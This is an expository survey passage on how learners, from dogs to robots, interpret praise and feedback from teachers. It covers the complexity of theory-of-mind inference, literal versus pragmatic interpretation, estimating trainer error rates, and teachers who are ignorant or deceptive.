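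*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) examines how hard it is to reason about other people's beliefs. The input is a description of what each person considers possible, a series of events that some people may not notice, and a question about the result. For example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is whether Sally believes the marble is still in the basket. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

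Van de Pol and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one person and a single layer of belief, so limiting the depth of reasoning ("she thinks that he thinks") is not enough to make it tractable. With u updates and at most e possible events in each, the time is at most e^u multiplied by a polynomial, so keeping both numbers small helps. Three possible events at each of ten updates give a factor of 59,049, the same as the number of feedback sequences in the ten-step lesson. The model in that proof uses logic instead of probabilities, and nobody in it chooses signals in order to teach, so the result does not apply directly to a pedagogic teacher. But it suggests that the length of the lesson matters more than the number of levels of belief.

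In *Intractability of Bayesian belief-updating during communication*, van de Braak, de Haan and colleagues (2022) studied how people learn what a speaker's words mean during a conversation. Someone who learns that the pink fruit is the dragonfruit still has to work out whether the word refers to its colour, its shape or some combination of features. The number of possible belief updates grows exponentially with the number of features. Van de Braak and colleagues proved that several variants of the leading models are intractable. A learner that must work out both what its teacher wants and what "good" means faces a similar problem.

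Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, cite a stronger result that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete in games where several agents share a reward but see different things. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of such a problem, whether or not P equals NP. Assistance games are a special case in which the person knows everything the robot knows and also her own goal. Malik and colleagues exploited this property, so the general result doesn't show that assistance games are equally hard.

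In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler game that lasts one step but repeats many times. In each round a person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Even so, the researchers found polynomial-time algorithms for the two players whose long-run reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

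The 63 per cent comes from diminishing returns. Each response that the assistant settles on gives the person another option, and a new option is worth less to someone who already has good ones. For many problems with diminishing returns, fast algorithms can guarantee 63 per cent of the best result. The players approach this guarantee slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they need 16 times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall, or four times as many if they start with a shared code that links the person's actions to the assistant's policies. The proof also requires that the preferences do not depend on how the players have behaved. A dog's owner may not meet this condition, because what the owner wants next often depends on what the dog has just done.

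### Worst cases and typical cases

All these results concern the hardest examples of a problem, and ordinary examples may be much easier. Van de Pol and colleagues illustrate this with the travelling salesperson problem of finding a short route that visits every city once and returns to the start. The problem is NP-hard, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the best route goes around it. If only a few cities lie inside the circle, the problem is still fairly easy.

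Researchers can therefore look for the feature that makes a model hard to compute and check whether real situations have it. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* describes how van Rooij and colleagues proved a general model of human communication intractable, then found restrictions that would make it tractable. For lessons, the bound of e^u suggests restricting the number of signals the learner has to interpret together. If a dog hears three words of praise on each walk and carries its beliefs over from one walk to the next, it never has to consider all the possible sequences for a whole month of walks.

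An intractability result also doesn't show that people can't do a task, because they may solve only the easier cases or settle for answers that are roughly right. A tractable problem can still be hard for people. Van de Pol and colleagues note that people may struggle with several layers of belief because their working memory is limited.

### Approximations and their costs

Sampling replaces a long list of hypotheses with a random selection. With 1,000 samples, the estimate of a probability near 0.5 has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, whether the full list has two thousand hypotheses or a trillion. But the sample shrinks as feedback rules out hypotheses. If each signal rules out half, only about one of the 1,000 is left after ten signals. The learner then has to find new hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far, which may be as hard as the original problem.

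A planner can also sample possible futures. Malik and colleagues combined their update with a method that estimates the value of each action by simulating games. In a cooking task with four recipes and four ingredients, where success was worth 1, the combination reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations. The same method without the update reached 0.43, and a more specialised method reached 0.51. The results varied considerably, with reported margins of 0.12 to 0.22.

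One-step planning assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next action. With 20 goals and four actions per player, the program evaluates only 320 combinations of a goal and one action from each player. It takes the action with the highest average value across the goals, weighted by their probabilities. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this method is exact in games where the person's first action can reveal the goal without giving up any reward. In other games, it undervalues actions that are useful only for the information they provide.

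*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this averaging method with sampling, which picks one goal at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for that goal. Averaging was safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable, because it kept both within reach. But in one problem where the program had inferred the wrong goal, averaging failed, while sampling sometimes helped the person because it happened to pick the right one.

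A teacher who plans only one step ahead can also overlook how a long message delays the next one. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that sends alerts to someone supervising firefighting drones. If one drone faces high winds and another's battery is about to fail, a detailed warning about the wind delays the warning about the battery. The program therefore examines every sequence of messages up to a fixed number of steps ahead. With 20 short messages and five steps, it would examine 3.2 million sequences, while a program that looks one step ahead would examine only 20 options. In the paper's comparison with simpler methods, the benefit depended on combining this planning with a realistic model of what the supervisor was already aware of.

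Limiting the levels of recursion saves less computation than one might expect. Each level takes little computation for a single signal, and for a whole lesson most of the computation comes from the number of columns, which stays the same. Extra levels require much more computation if the teacher isn't sure what the learner believes. With 20 goals and probabilities in steps of 0.1, the learner could have any of about 20 million different beliefs, and a careful teacher would need a probability for each. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by giving the teacher a single best guess at the learner's belief. They assume that the learner starts with a known belief and updates it predictably, which is reasonable for a program but less so for a dog.

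### Training a network to imitate the inference

Another option is to do the computationally intensive reasoning during training, so that a neural network can later give an approximate answer in one step. This is called amortising the inference. White, Mu and Goodman, in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, explore whether human speakers learn to do something similar instead of reasoning through the rational speech act model each time.

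Whether a network saves work depends on which calculation it replaces. A network could take the learner's current beliefs about 20 goals, its tile, its action and the signal as inputs, and output updated beliefs. With one layer of 64 hidden units, it would have about 4,300 weights and need roughly one multiplication for each. That is far more than the 60 calculations in one exact pass for a single signal, but less than 1/200 of the 1.2 million for a ten-step lesson. The network saves this work only if the current beliefs are enough to interpret the next signal without the rest of the history.

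Milli and colleagues used networks for concepts that would need a very large table. In their rectangle task, even if every coordinate had to be a whole number from −10 to 10, there would be 44,100 rectangles and about 97,000 pairs of points to show, so the table would have 4.3 billion entries. With the one-round training described earlier, the student learned from ten random points per rectangle, and the teacher could then convey a rectangle with two. In another task, the student learned to locate two clusters from five random examples, and the teacher then learned to convey them with two, one near the centre of each. Once trained, the teacher network produces its next example from the true concept and the student's latest guess, without searching through the alternatives.

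Yuan and colleagues trained a teacher and a student in turn on a game in which the student had to identify an object from the teacher's messages. A trained pair can play with new sets of objects without further training, whereas an earlier method based on nested beliefs has to repeat its planning for every game. When the messages had human meanings from the start, the number of messages the pair needed came close to the recursive teaching dimension, which measures how many examples a cooperative teacher needs in the worst case.

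The main drawback is that a network learns to interpret the particular teacher it was trained with. If an owner makes mistakes 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, a Bayesian learner can change one number, but a network needs retraining unless its designers made the error rate an input and varied it during training. The network may also give confident answers to histories unlike any in its training, and there is no simple way to check them.

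### Repeating a question instead of reasoning further

A learner can also save computation by gathering more evidence. In *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) compared two groups of simulated speakers and listeners. Those in one group reasoned about each other, and those in the other could signal that they hadn't understood. The ability to ask for clarification reduced computation but made conversations longer.

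A dog can't ask its owner what "good" meant, but it can repeat the action. In the faint-praise example, a literal teacher calls the best action "good" half the time and an acceptable one "good" every time. If the owner chooses the word independently each time, a dog that hears "good" three times in a row should assign a probability of (1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1) = 1/9 to the action being best. A pragmatic dog reaches the same belief after one "good" and three rounds of recursion. Repetition works poorly when attempts are dangerous or take a lot of time or effort, and it adds no information if the owner always gives the same grade to the same action.

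### Comparing the learners

The table gives rough figures for a world with 20 states, four actions, three signals and 20 possible goals if the learner uses them. It leaves out planning before the lesson and the training of the network. The figures for the ten-step lesson are for one sequence of actions.

| Learner | Numbers stored | Calculations per signal | What it must know about the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
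| Q-learner | 80 | About 5 | Nothing |
| COACH, with one parameter per action in each state | 80 | About 4 | That feedback follows the advantage, or differs from it by the same amount for every action in a state |
| Advise | 80 | About 4 | How often the labels are accurate |
| SABL | 80 | About 4 | Error rate and both silence rates |
| I-SABL | 240 | About 80 for each revision of its guess at the policy | Error rate |
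| Action-signalling learner with a full list of policies | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | How sharply feedback separates right actions from wrong ones |
| Action-signalling learner with separate beliefs about each state | 80 | About 4 | The same |
| Literal learner with a list of goals | 420, including the best action for each goal in each state | About 20 | Error rate, silence rates and every goal the teacher might have |
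| Pragmatic learner, one signal at a time | 480 | About 60 per level | Possible goals, the starting meaning of each signal, its cost, the teacher's rationality parameter and the number of levels the teacher uses |
| Pragmatic learner, ten-step lesson | 1.2 million | 1.2 million per level | The same, and how far ahead the teacher plans |
| Small trained network | About 4,300 | About 4,300 | Nothing explicit, but it needs training with a similar teacher |

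## Checking the assumed teacher against the real one

A learner that misjudges its teacher can draw false conclusions from accurate feedback. We can measure this error in the faint-praise example, where an action was equally likely to be best, acceptable or wrong. On hearing "good", a literal learner gave "best" a probability of 1/3 and a pragmatic learner gave it 1/5. The log loss of a belief, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the learner gave to the truth. The loss is 0 if the learner was certain of the truth, 0.69 if it gave the truth even odds, and infinite if it ruled the truth out.

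When a literal teacher is paired with a literal learner, the teacher says "good" after the best action half the time, and the learner's loss is then ln 3 = 1.099. The teacher always says "good" after an acceptable action, and the loss is then ln 1.5 = 0.405. "Very good" and "bad" leave the learner in no doubt, so the loss is zero. The average loss is (0.5 × 1.099 + 0.405 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.318. The table gives the results for the other pairings, after one round of recursion with α = 1. The mixed learner assumes the teacher is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic, so after "good" it assigns a probability of 3/11 to the action being the best one.

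| Learner | Loss with a literal teacher | Loss with a pedagogic teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.318 | 0.227 |
| Pragmatic | 0.343 | 0.209 |
| Mixed | 0.323 | 0.214 |

Pragmatic interpretation does 0.018 better than literal interpretation if the teacher is pedagogic and 0.024 worse if the teacher is literal, so it is better on average only if the chance of a pedagogic teacher is above 57 per cent. The mixed learner is never more than 0.006 worse than a learner that assumes the correct type of teacher.

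More recursion increases the learner's expected loss when the teacher is literal. With α = 2, three rounds raise the loss to 1.60, compared with 1.10 for a learner that ignores the grades. With unlimited recursion, the learner takes "good" to rule out "best", so its expected loss is infinite. If that learner keeps a 1 per cent probability that its teacher is literal, the loss falls to 0.89.

These figures depend on how heavily log loss penalises misplaced confidence. If only each learner's best guess is scored, the three learners in the table do equally well, because they all guess "acceptable" after "good".

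### The case for literal interpretation

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the order of the four losses for the literal and pragmatic learners is no accident. They considered any common-payoff game, meaning one in which both players receive the same payoff U. This could be the reward from a task or the accuracy of the learner's inference. Call the literal teacher T₀ and the pedagogic one T₁, and call the literal learner L₀ and the pragmatic one L₁. Then

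U(T₁, L₁) ≥ U(T₁, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₁).

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- L₁ is the best response to T₁, so no other learner does better with T₁.
- T₁ has taken L₀'s reasoning into account, so T₁ does at least as well with L₀ as T₀ does.
- L₀ is the best response to T₀, so no other learner does better with T₀.

The teacher doesn't have to be fully rational. It is enough that thinking about the learner doesn't make the teaching worse.

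It follows that a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher never does better than a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher. Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation is more robust, but the theorem compares pairs with different teachers, and a learner can't choose its teacher. In the table, most of the gap between 0.227 and 0.343 comes from the pedagogic teacher's better feedback. The learner needs to know how much performance it would lose if each assumption were wrong, and the theorem doesn't rank those losses.

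The evidence from people is stronger. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 online workers crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the points the learner scored on another grid. Simulated learners then guessed the reward function from each route.

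As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did worst with people who weren't trying to teach. But it did slightly worse than the literal learner with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. This contradicts the first inequality, so the real teachers must have differed from the model of a pedagogic teacher.

One difference from the assumed teacher was that real people varied. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model was better for only 70.0 per cent of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent were pedagogic, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner was still ahead in the simulation, so people must also have departed from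 the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

The participants gave demonstrations, so the size of the effect may be different for praise. The theorem still applies to praise because it does not depend on the kind of signal.

### The reply from assistance games

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what a person does, and so give the person more control, even if their model of the person is inaccurate. Their block-building task, described earlier, can test this claim. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is below 1/3, a literal robot always builds the tall shape, while a pragmatic one takes a block at the side to mean "wide" and a block on top to mean "tall".

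This control helps only people who know the signalling code. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't trying to signal will place the block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. The payoffs give these average rewards, out of a possible 2.

| Prior belief in the wide shape | Literal robot, any person | Pragmatic robot, person who signals | Pragmatic robot, person who doesn't | Share of people who must signal for the pragmatic robot to do better |
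|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14% |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds in every row, so the reply doesn't refute the theorem. It instead proposes judging the robot by what a person could achieve after learning how it interprets them. That standard makes sense for someone who uses the same robot every day and can see its mistakes, but less so for a stranger with one attempt. The last column also shows that the theorem can't settle the matter alone, because with a prior of 0.3, the pragmatic robot is the better choice even if five people in six don't signal.

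The greater responsiveness also causes the pragmatic learner's losses in the faint-praise example. Hearing "good" lowers its belief in "best", which is a mistake if the teacher is literal.

### Estimating error and silence rates

Since the better assumption depends on the teacher, a learner should test its assumption where it can. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model helps.

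The learner can start most easily by checking the teacher's responses to actions it already knows to be right or wrong. Suppose a dog takes 20 right steps and 20 wrong ones. Its owner praises 12 of the right steps, scolds 2 and ignores 6. The owner scolds 15 of the wrong steps, praises 1 and ignores 4. Three of the 30 responses were mistaken, so the estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points. The owner was silent after 30 per cent of right steps and 20 per cent of wrong ones. That difference is smaller than its standard error of 14 points, so the dog should not yet treat silence as evidence about whether a step was right.

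A learner without such a test set can estimate accuracy as it goes, if it also has some experience of its own. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, start by assuming that a trainer's labels are right half the time. The learner uses its own rewards and the labels so far to estimate the probability P that an action is best. It then revises the trainer's accuracy to

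(P × approvals + (1 − P) × disapprovals) ÷ (all labels),

and repeats the two steps. If P is 0.9 and the action has eight approvals and two disapprovals, the revised accuracy is (7.2 + 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.74.

In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, a learner that estimated each trainer's accuracy converged on the true values and did better than one that assumed 0.8 for everyone. A trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time was about as useful to it as one who was right 80 per cent of the time, because it could reverse the labels. Assuming 0.8 for the 20 per cent trainer severely harmed learning. Two approvals from that trainer should lower the belief that an action is right from 0.5 to 0.06, but a learner that assumes 0.8 raises it to 0.94.

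An estimated accuracy near 0.5 is a sign of trouble. In the simulations in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), learning from yes-or-no feedback succeeded at error rates below 50 per cent and failed at 50 per cent or above. An estimate that has hardly moved from its starting value is a less obvious sign. *LADDER* (2026), a study of self-assessment under noisy feedback, warns that this can happen when informative feedback is sparse. Running the estimate from two different starting values exposes the problem, because the two results will differ if there is too little data. Erskine and colleagues address it by keeping a probability distribution over each trainer's accuracy, so the learner can tell a well-supported 0.8 from a guess.

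### Testing whether feedback follows the learner's progress

Error rates describe a teacher well only if they stay constant. A teacher who reports the advantage stops praising a step once the learner has mastered it, so the learner should compare responses to the same action at different times. If the owner praised 18 of the dog's first 20 forward steps from tile 2 but only 8 of the latest 20, the rate of praise has very probably changed, because a constant rate would produce so large a gap in only about two of every thousand lessons.

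Fading praise could also mean that the owner is bored. To find out, the dog can deliberately do badly for a while and then take the step again. If the owner is responding to improvement, praise should return. A learner like COACH would then suit this owner better than one that treats every comment as a judgment of the action alone. If praise doesn't return, the owner's silence rate has probably risen, and the dog should re-estimate it using only recent responses.

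### Predicting feedback that the model has not seen

The learner can also fit each candidate model to the early part of a lesson and use it to predict the rest. In the faint-praise example, the literal teacher says "good" after half of the best actions and the pedagogic teacher after a quarter of them. If an owner says "good" after 12 of 24 actions that the dog knows were best, that record is about 32 times as probable under the literal model as under the pedagogic one. If the owner says it after only 6 of them, the record is about 23 times as probable under the pedagogic model. Telling the two apart therefore takes about two dozen grades, and more if the dog isn't sure which actions were best.

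The best model of those compared may still be a poor one. A useful minimum standard is a baseline that ignores the learner's action and predicts each grade from how often the teacher has used it. A feedback model that can't beat this baseline hasn't captured what the grades mean. A single grade to which a model assigns zero probability also refutes it. Milli and Dragan found that mixing just 1 per cent of either of their two models into the other fitted people's demonstrations far better than the other alone.

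Poor predictions can also mean that the right goal is missing from the learner's list, as the birdbath was for the dog on the lawn. If the owner scolds five steps east and five steps west, five of those ten comments would be mistakes whichever northern gate was the goal. An owner with an error rate of 10 per cent would make five or more mistakes in ten comments about once in 600 times.

Accurate prediction of feedback doesn't guarantee accurate inference from it, as Milli and Dragan show with a small example. In a version with a dog, the owner praises two right steps and ignores one, and scolds four wrong steps and ignores two. Under model A, the owner ignores a third of wrong steps, which is correct, while under model B the share is two-thirds. Both models have the correct share for right steps. The owner's responses are four times as probable under model A as under model B. But a dog that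 starts out thinking right and wrong steps equally likely does better with model B, which gives a probability of 0.148 to the correct classification of all nine steps, compared with 0.125 for model A.

Model B does better because two errors cancel out. Wrong steps were twice as common as right ones, so the dog should have taken silence as a sign of a wrong step. The dog's prior understated how common wrong steps were, but model B offset this by overestimating how often silence follows one. If the dog corrects its prior, model A does as well as model B did. The learner should therefore check its prior too and, wherever it can find out which actions were right, score its conclusions as well as its predictions.

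### Choosing a fallback

If the learner has only a few grades, the literal model is a reasonable default because it assumes the least about the teacher's reasoning. With more data, a mixture is attractive, and it worked well for the planning teachers described earlier. But when Milli and Dragan gave their pragmatic learner a mixture that predicted people's demonstrations much better, the learner's inferences did not improve.

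A literal model can also be wrong about how a teacher makes mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare learners that knew a person's kind of irrationality with learners that always assumed softmax choice. Assuming the wrong kind did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes softmax choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. If every available model fits badly, it is safest for the learner to let each comment change its beliefs less and to rely more on its own experience.

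### Children who assess their evaluators

Young children seem to carry out a simple version of the first check. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues showed people videos of two teachers, who each commented on six tracings of shapes, three clearly good and three clearly bad. One teacher called all six "great". The other called the good ones "great" and the bad ones "okay". Participants then chose between two tracings hidden in envelopes, one that the first teacher had called great and one that the second had.

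Of 86 adults, 87.2 per cent chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised. Of 40 children aged four and five, who chose between their own tracings, 72.5 per cent did the same. The children might have valued the praise only because that teacher seldom gave it, so in another experiment both teachers gave the same amount of praise. The second teacher praised the three bad tracings and called the good ones okay. Of 23 four-year-olds, 73.9 per cent still trusted the teacher whose praise matched the quality of the tracings.

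Three good and three bad examples are enough to justify this choice. A standard way to avoid certainty from few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. A learner that does this estimates that the selective teacher praises 80 per cent of good tracings and 20 per cent of bad ones. If the learner initially thinks a tracing is equally likely to be good or bad, praise from that teacher raises the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.8, while praise from the teacher who likes everything leaves it at 0.5.

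The children could do this only because they could judge the tracings in the videos for themselves, and the researchers excluded those who couldn't. Both groups came from preschools, at least one of which was attached to a university, and watched simple videos instead of dealing with a teacher they knew. The experiments also don't show that children reason about why a teacher chose one word over another. When asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93 per cent of adults named the one who praised everything, but the children's answers were no better than chance.

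### Learners who correct their teacher

Sometimes the teacher has the wrong model of the learner. An owner who doesn't know that a neighbour has been training the dog may go on praising steps the dog mastered a week ago. The dog could try to allow for this when it interprets the praise, but a learner that can talk could also correct the teacher. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposed that a learner should model what its teacher believes about it and choose its replies accordingly.

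*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested such a learner with 30 people, who taught it a rule by sorting cards into two bins. People tend to keep showing cards that illustrate the rule and neglect those that would rule out alternatives. When the learner detected this, it made an "understanding statement". For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to want it to know the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. Each person also taught two simpler learners, which described only their own uncertainty, sometimes in two statements at once.

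People's next cards were significantly more informative after one learner's understanding statements than after the simpler learners' pairs of statements. People also rated this learner's feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others). But they were no more confident in their teaching, and many said they couldn't tell the learners apart.

In the conference paper *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2027, released in August 2026), Mirenzi and Admoni studied several teachers who take turns without seeing one another's lessons. Each teacher shows the learner a better and a worse arrangement of objects. The learner can reply with its own pair, chosen to correct the teacher's mistaken beliefs about the learner as much as possible.

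In simulations with four teachers and 20 features to learn, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 32 rounds to reach a set standard. It needed about 16 with teachers who always knew what it had learned, and 22 with teachers who knew only about their own lessons. Understanding statements reduced the 22 rounds to 19, which closed half the gap between the two kinds of teachers. Stating only the learner's average belief didn't help in a task of this size.

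The effect on people was smaller. In a study of 101 participants, each took turns teaching with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The learner ended up closer to the true preferences with understanding statements than without them. The average gain was 0.30 times the standard deviation of participants' individual gains. If those gains are normally distributed, about 62 per cent of people would do better with the statements. The targeted statements did not lead to significantly more improvement from participants' own rounds than statements of the average belief did.

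In both studies the teachers chose examples. Knowing the learner better should also help a teacher who gives grades, especially one who reports the advantage, but these experiments don't measure how much it helps.

### Whether language models reason about the learner

A learner taught by a language model faces the same choice of assumptions. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task previously given to people. In the task, a learner moves down a network of points and collects rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection.

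A good teacher infers what the learner knows from the route it took. If the learner passed by a large reward that was one step away, it probably didn't know about that step. A teacher who makes less effort reveals whichever connection touches the largest rewards. Each model taught 40 learners per session, in about 30 to 40 sessions. The researchers then compared each model's choices with those of several simulated teachers, including one that inferred the learner's knowledge and one that looked only at rewards.

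The teacher that inferred the learner's knowledge best described most models. People were more divided, with one group reasoning about the learner and another using shortcuts. Seven of the models taught well or badly on much the same networks as people did, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89.

In a further experiment, some models first had to name three connections that the learner probably didn't know. This exercise had improved people's teaching, even after it ended. The models named sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Harootonian and colleagues also caution that a model could have learned a shortcut that produces the same choices without representing what the learner knows. Every model's instructions also included the assumption that the learner had taken the best path available to it, which may have helped.

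These results make it reasonable to consider that a language model is a pedagogic teacher, but they don't justify assuming so when interpreting its praise. Revealing a connection is closer to instruction than to evaluation, and a model that chooses good hints might still praise indiscriminately.

### Teachers who are ignorant or have other aims

Everything so far assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and wants the learner to find it. If the teacher doesn't know the answer, a learner that assumes cooperation will mistake the effects of ignorance for evidence of what the teacher wants. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realise this will wrongly infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot thinks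 the person chose the worst option, and so becomes more confident in the opposite of what the person wants.

Suppose a dog has three routes home, each equally likely to be the shortest, and its owner has never noticed the third. The dog takes the first route and hears "very good". If the dog assumes the owner knows all three, it will never try the others. If it allows a 20 per cent chance that the owner has overlooked the third route, that route still has a 0.09 probability of being the shortest, which may make it worth trying once.

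A trainer's ignorance also makes repeated feedback misleading. Advise treats errors in different labels as independent, so with an accuracy of 0.8, five approvals raise the estimated probability that a step is correct from 0.5 to 0.999. But an owner who is mistaken about a step will usually make the same mistake every time. If the owner's errors come from false beliefs about 20 per cent of steps, the probability should stay at 0.8 however often the praise recurs. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy separately for different groups of situations, which would help identify situations the trainer doesn't understand.

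If the teacher has other aims, neither the model nor the theorem holds. The proof relies on the teacher and learner sharing a payoff, so that a teacher who understands the learner teaches it at least as well as one who does not. If the teacher wants the learner to believe something false, the same understanding makes deception easier. Interpreting the teacher literally does not protect the learner, because a literal learner also takes the teacher's words to be true.

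Flattery is a mild case. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its teacher says "very good" whatever the learner does, and that the teacher is otherwise literal. Hearing "very good" then raises the learner's belief that the action was best from 1/3 to only 0.6, whereas a trusting learner would be certain. If the teacher ever says "bad", the learner knows the teacher isn't a flatterer and can take later praise literally.

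The Pac-Man experiment showed that a learner with some way to check its teacher can easily deal with one who always lies, but a teacher who lies selectively is much harder to deal with. Such a teacher can comment accurately on every step the dog can check, until the dog trusts the comments completely, and then mislead it about the one step it can't check. Past accuracy can't rule this out, because a teacher who plans to lie once has good reason to be accurate until then.
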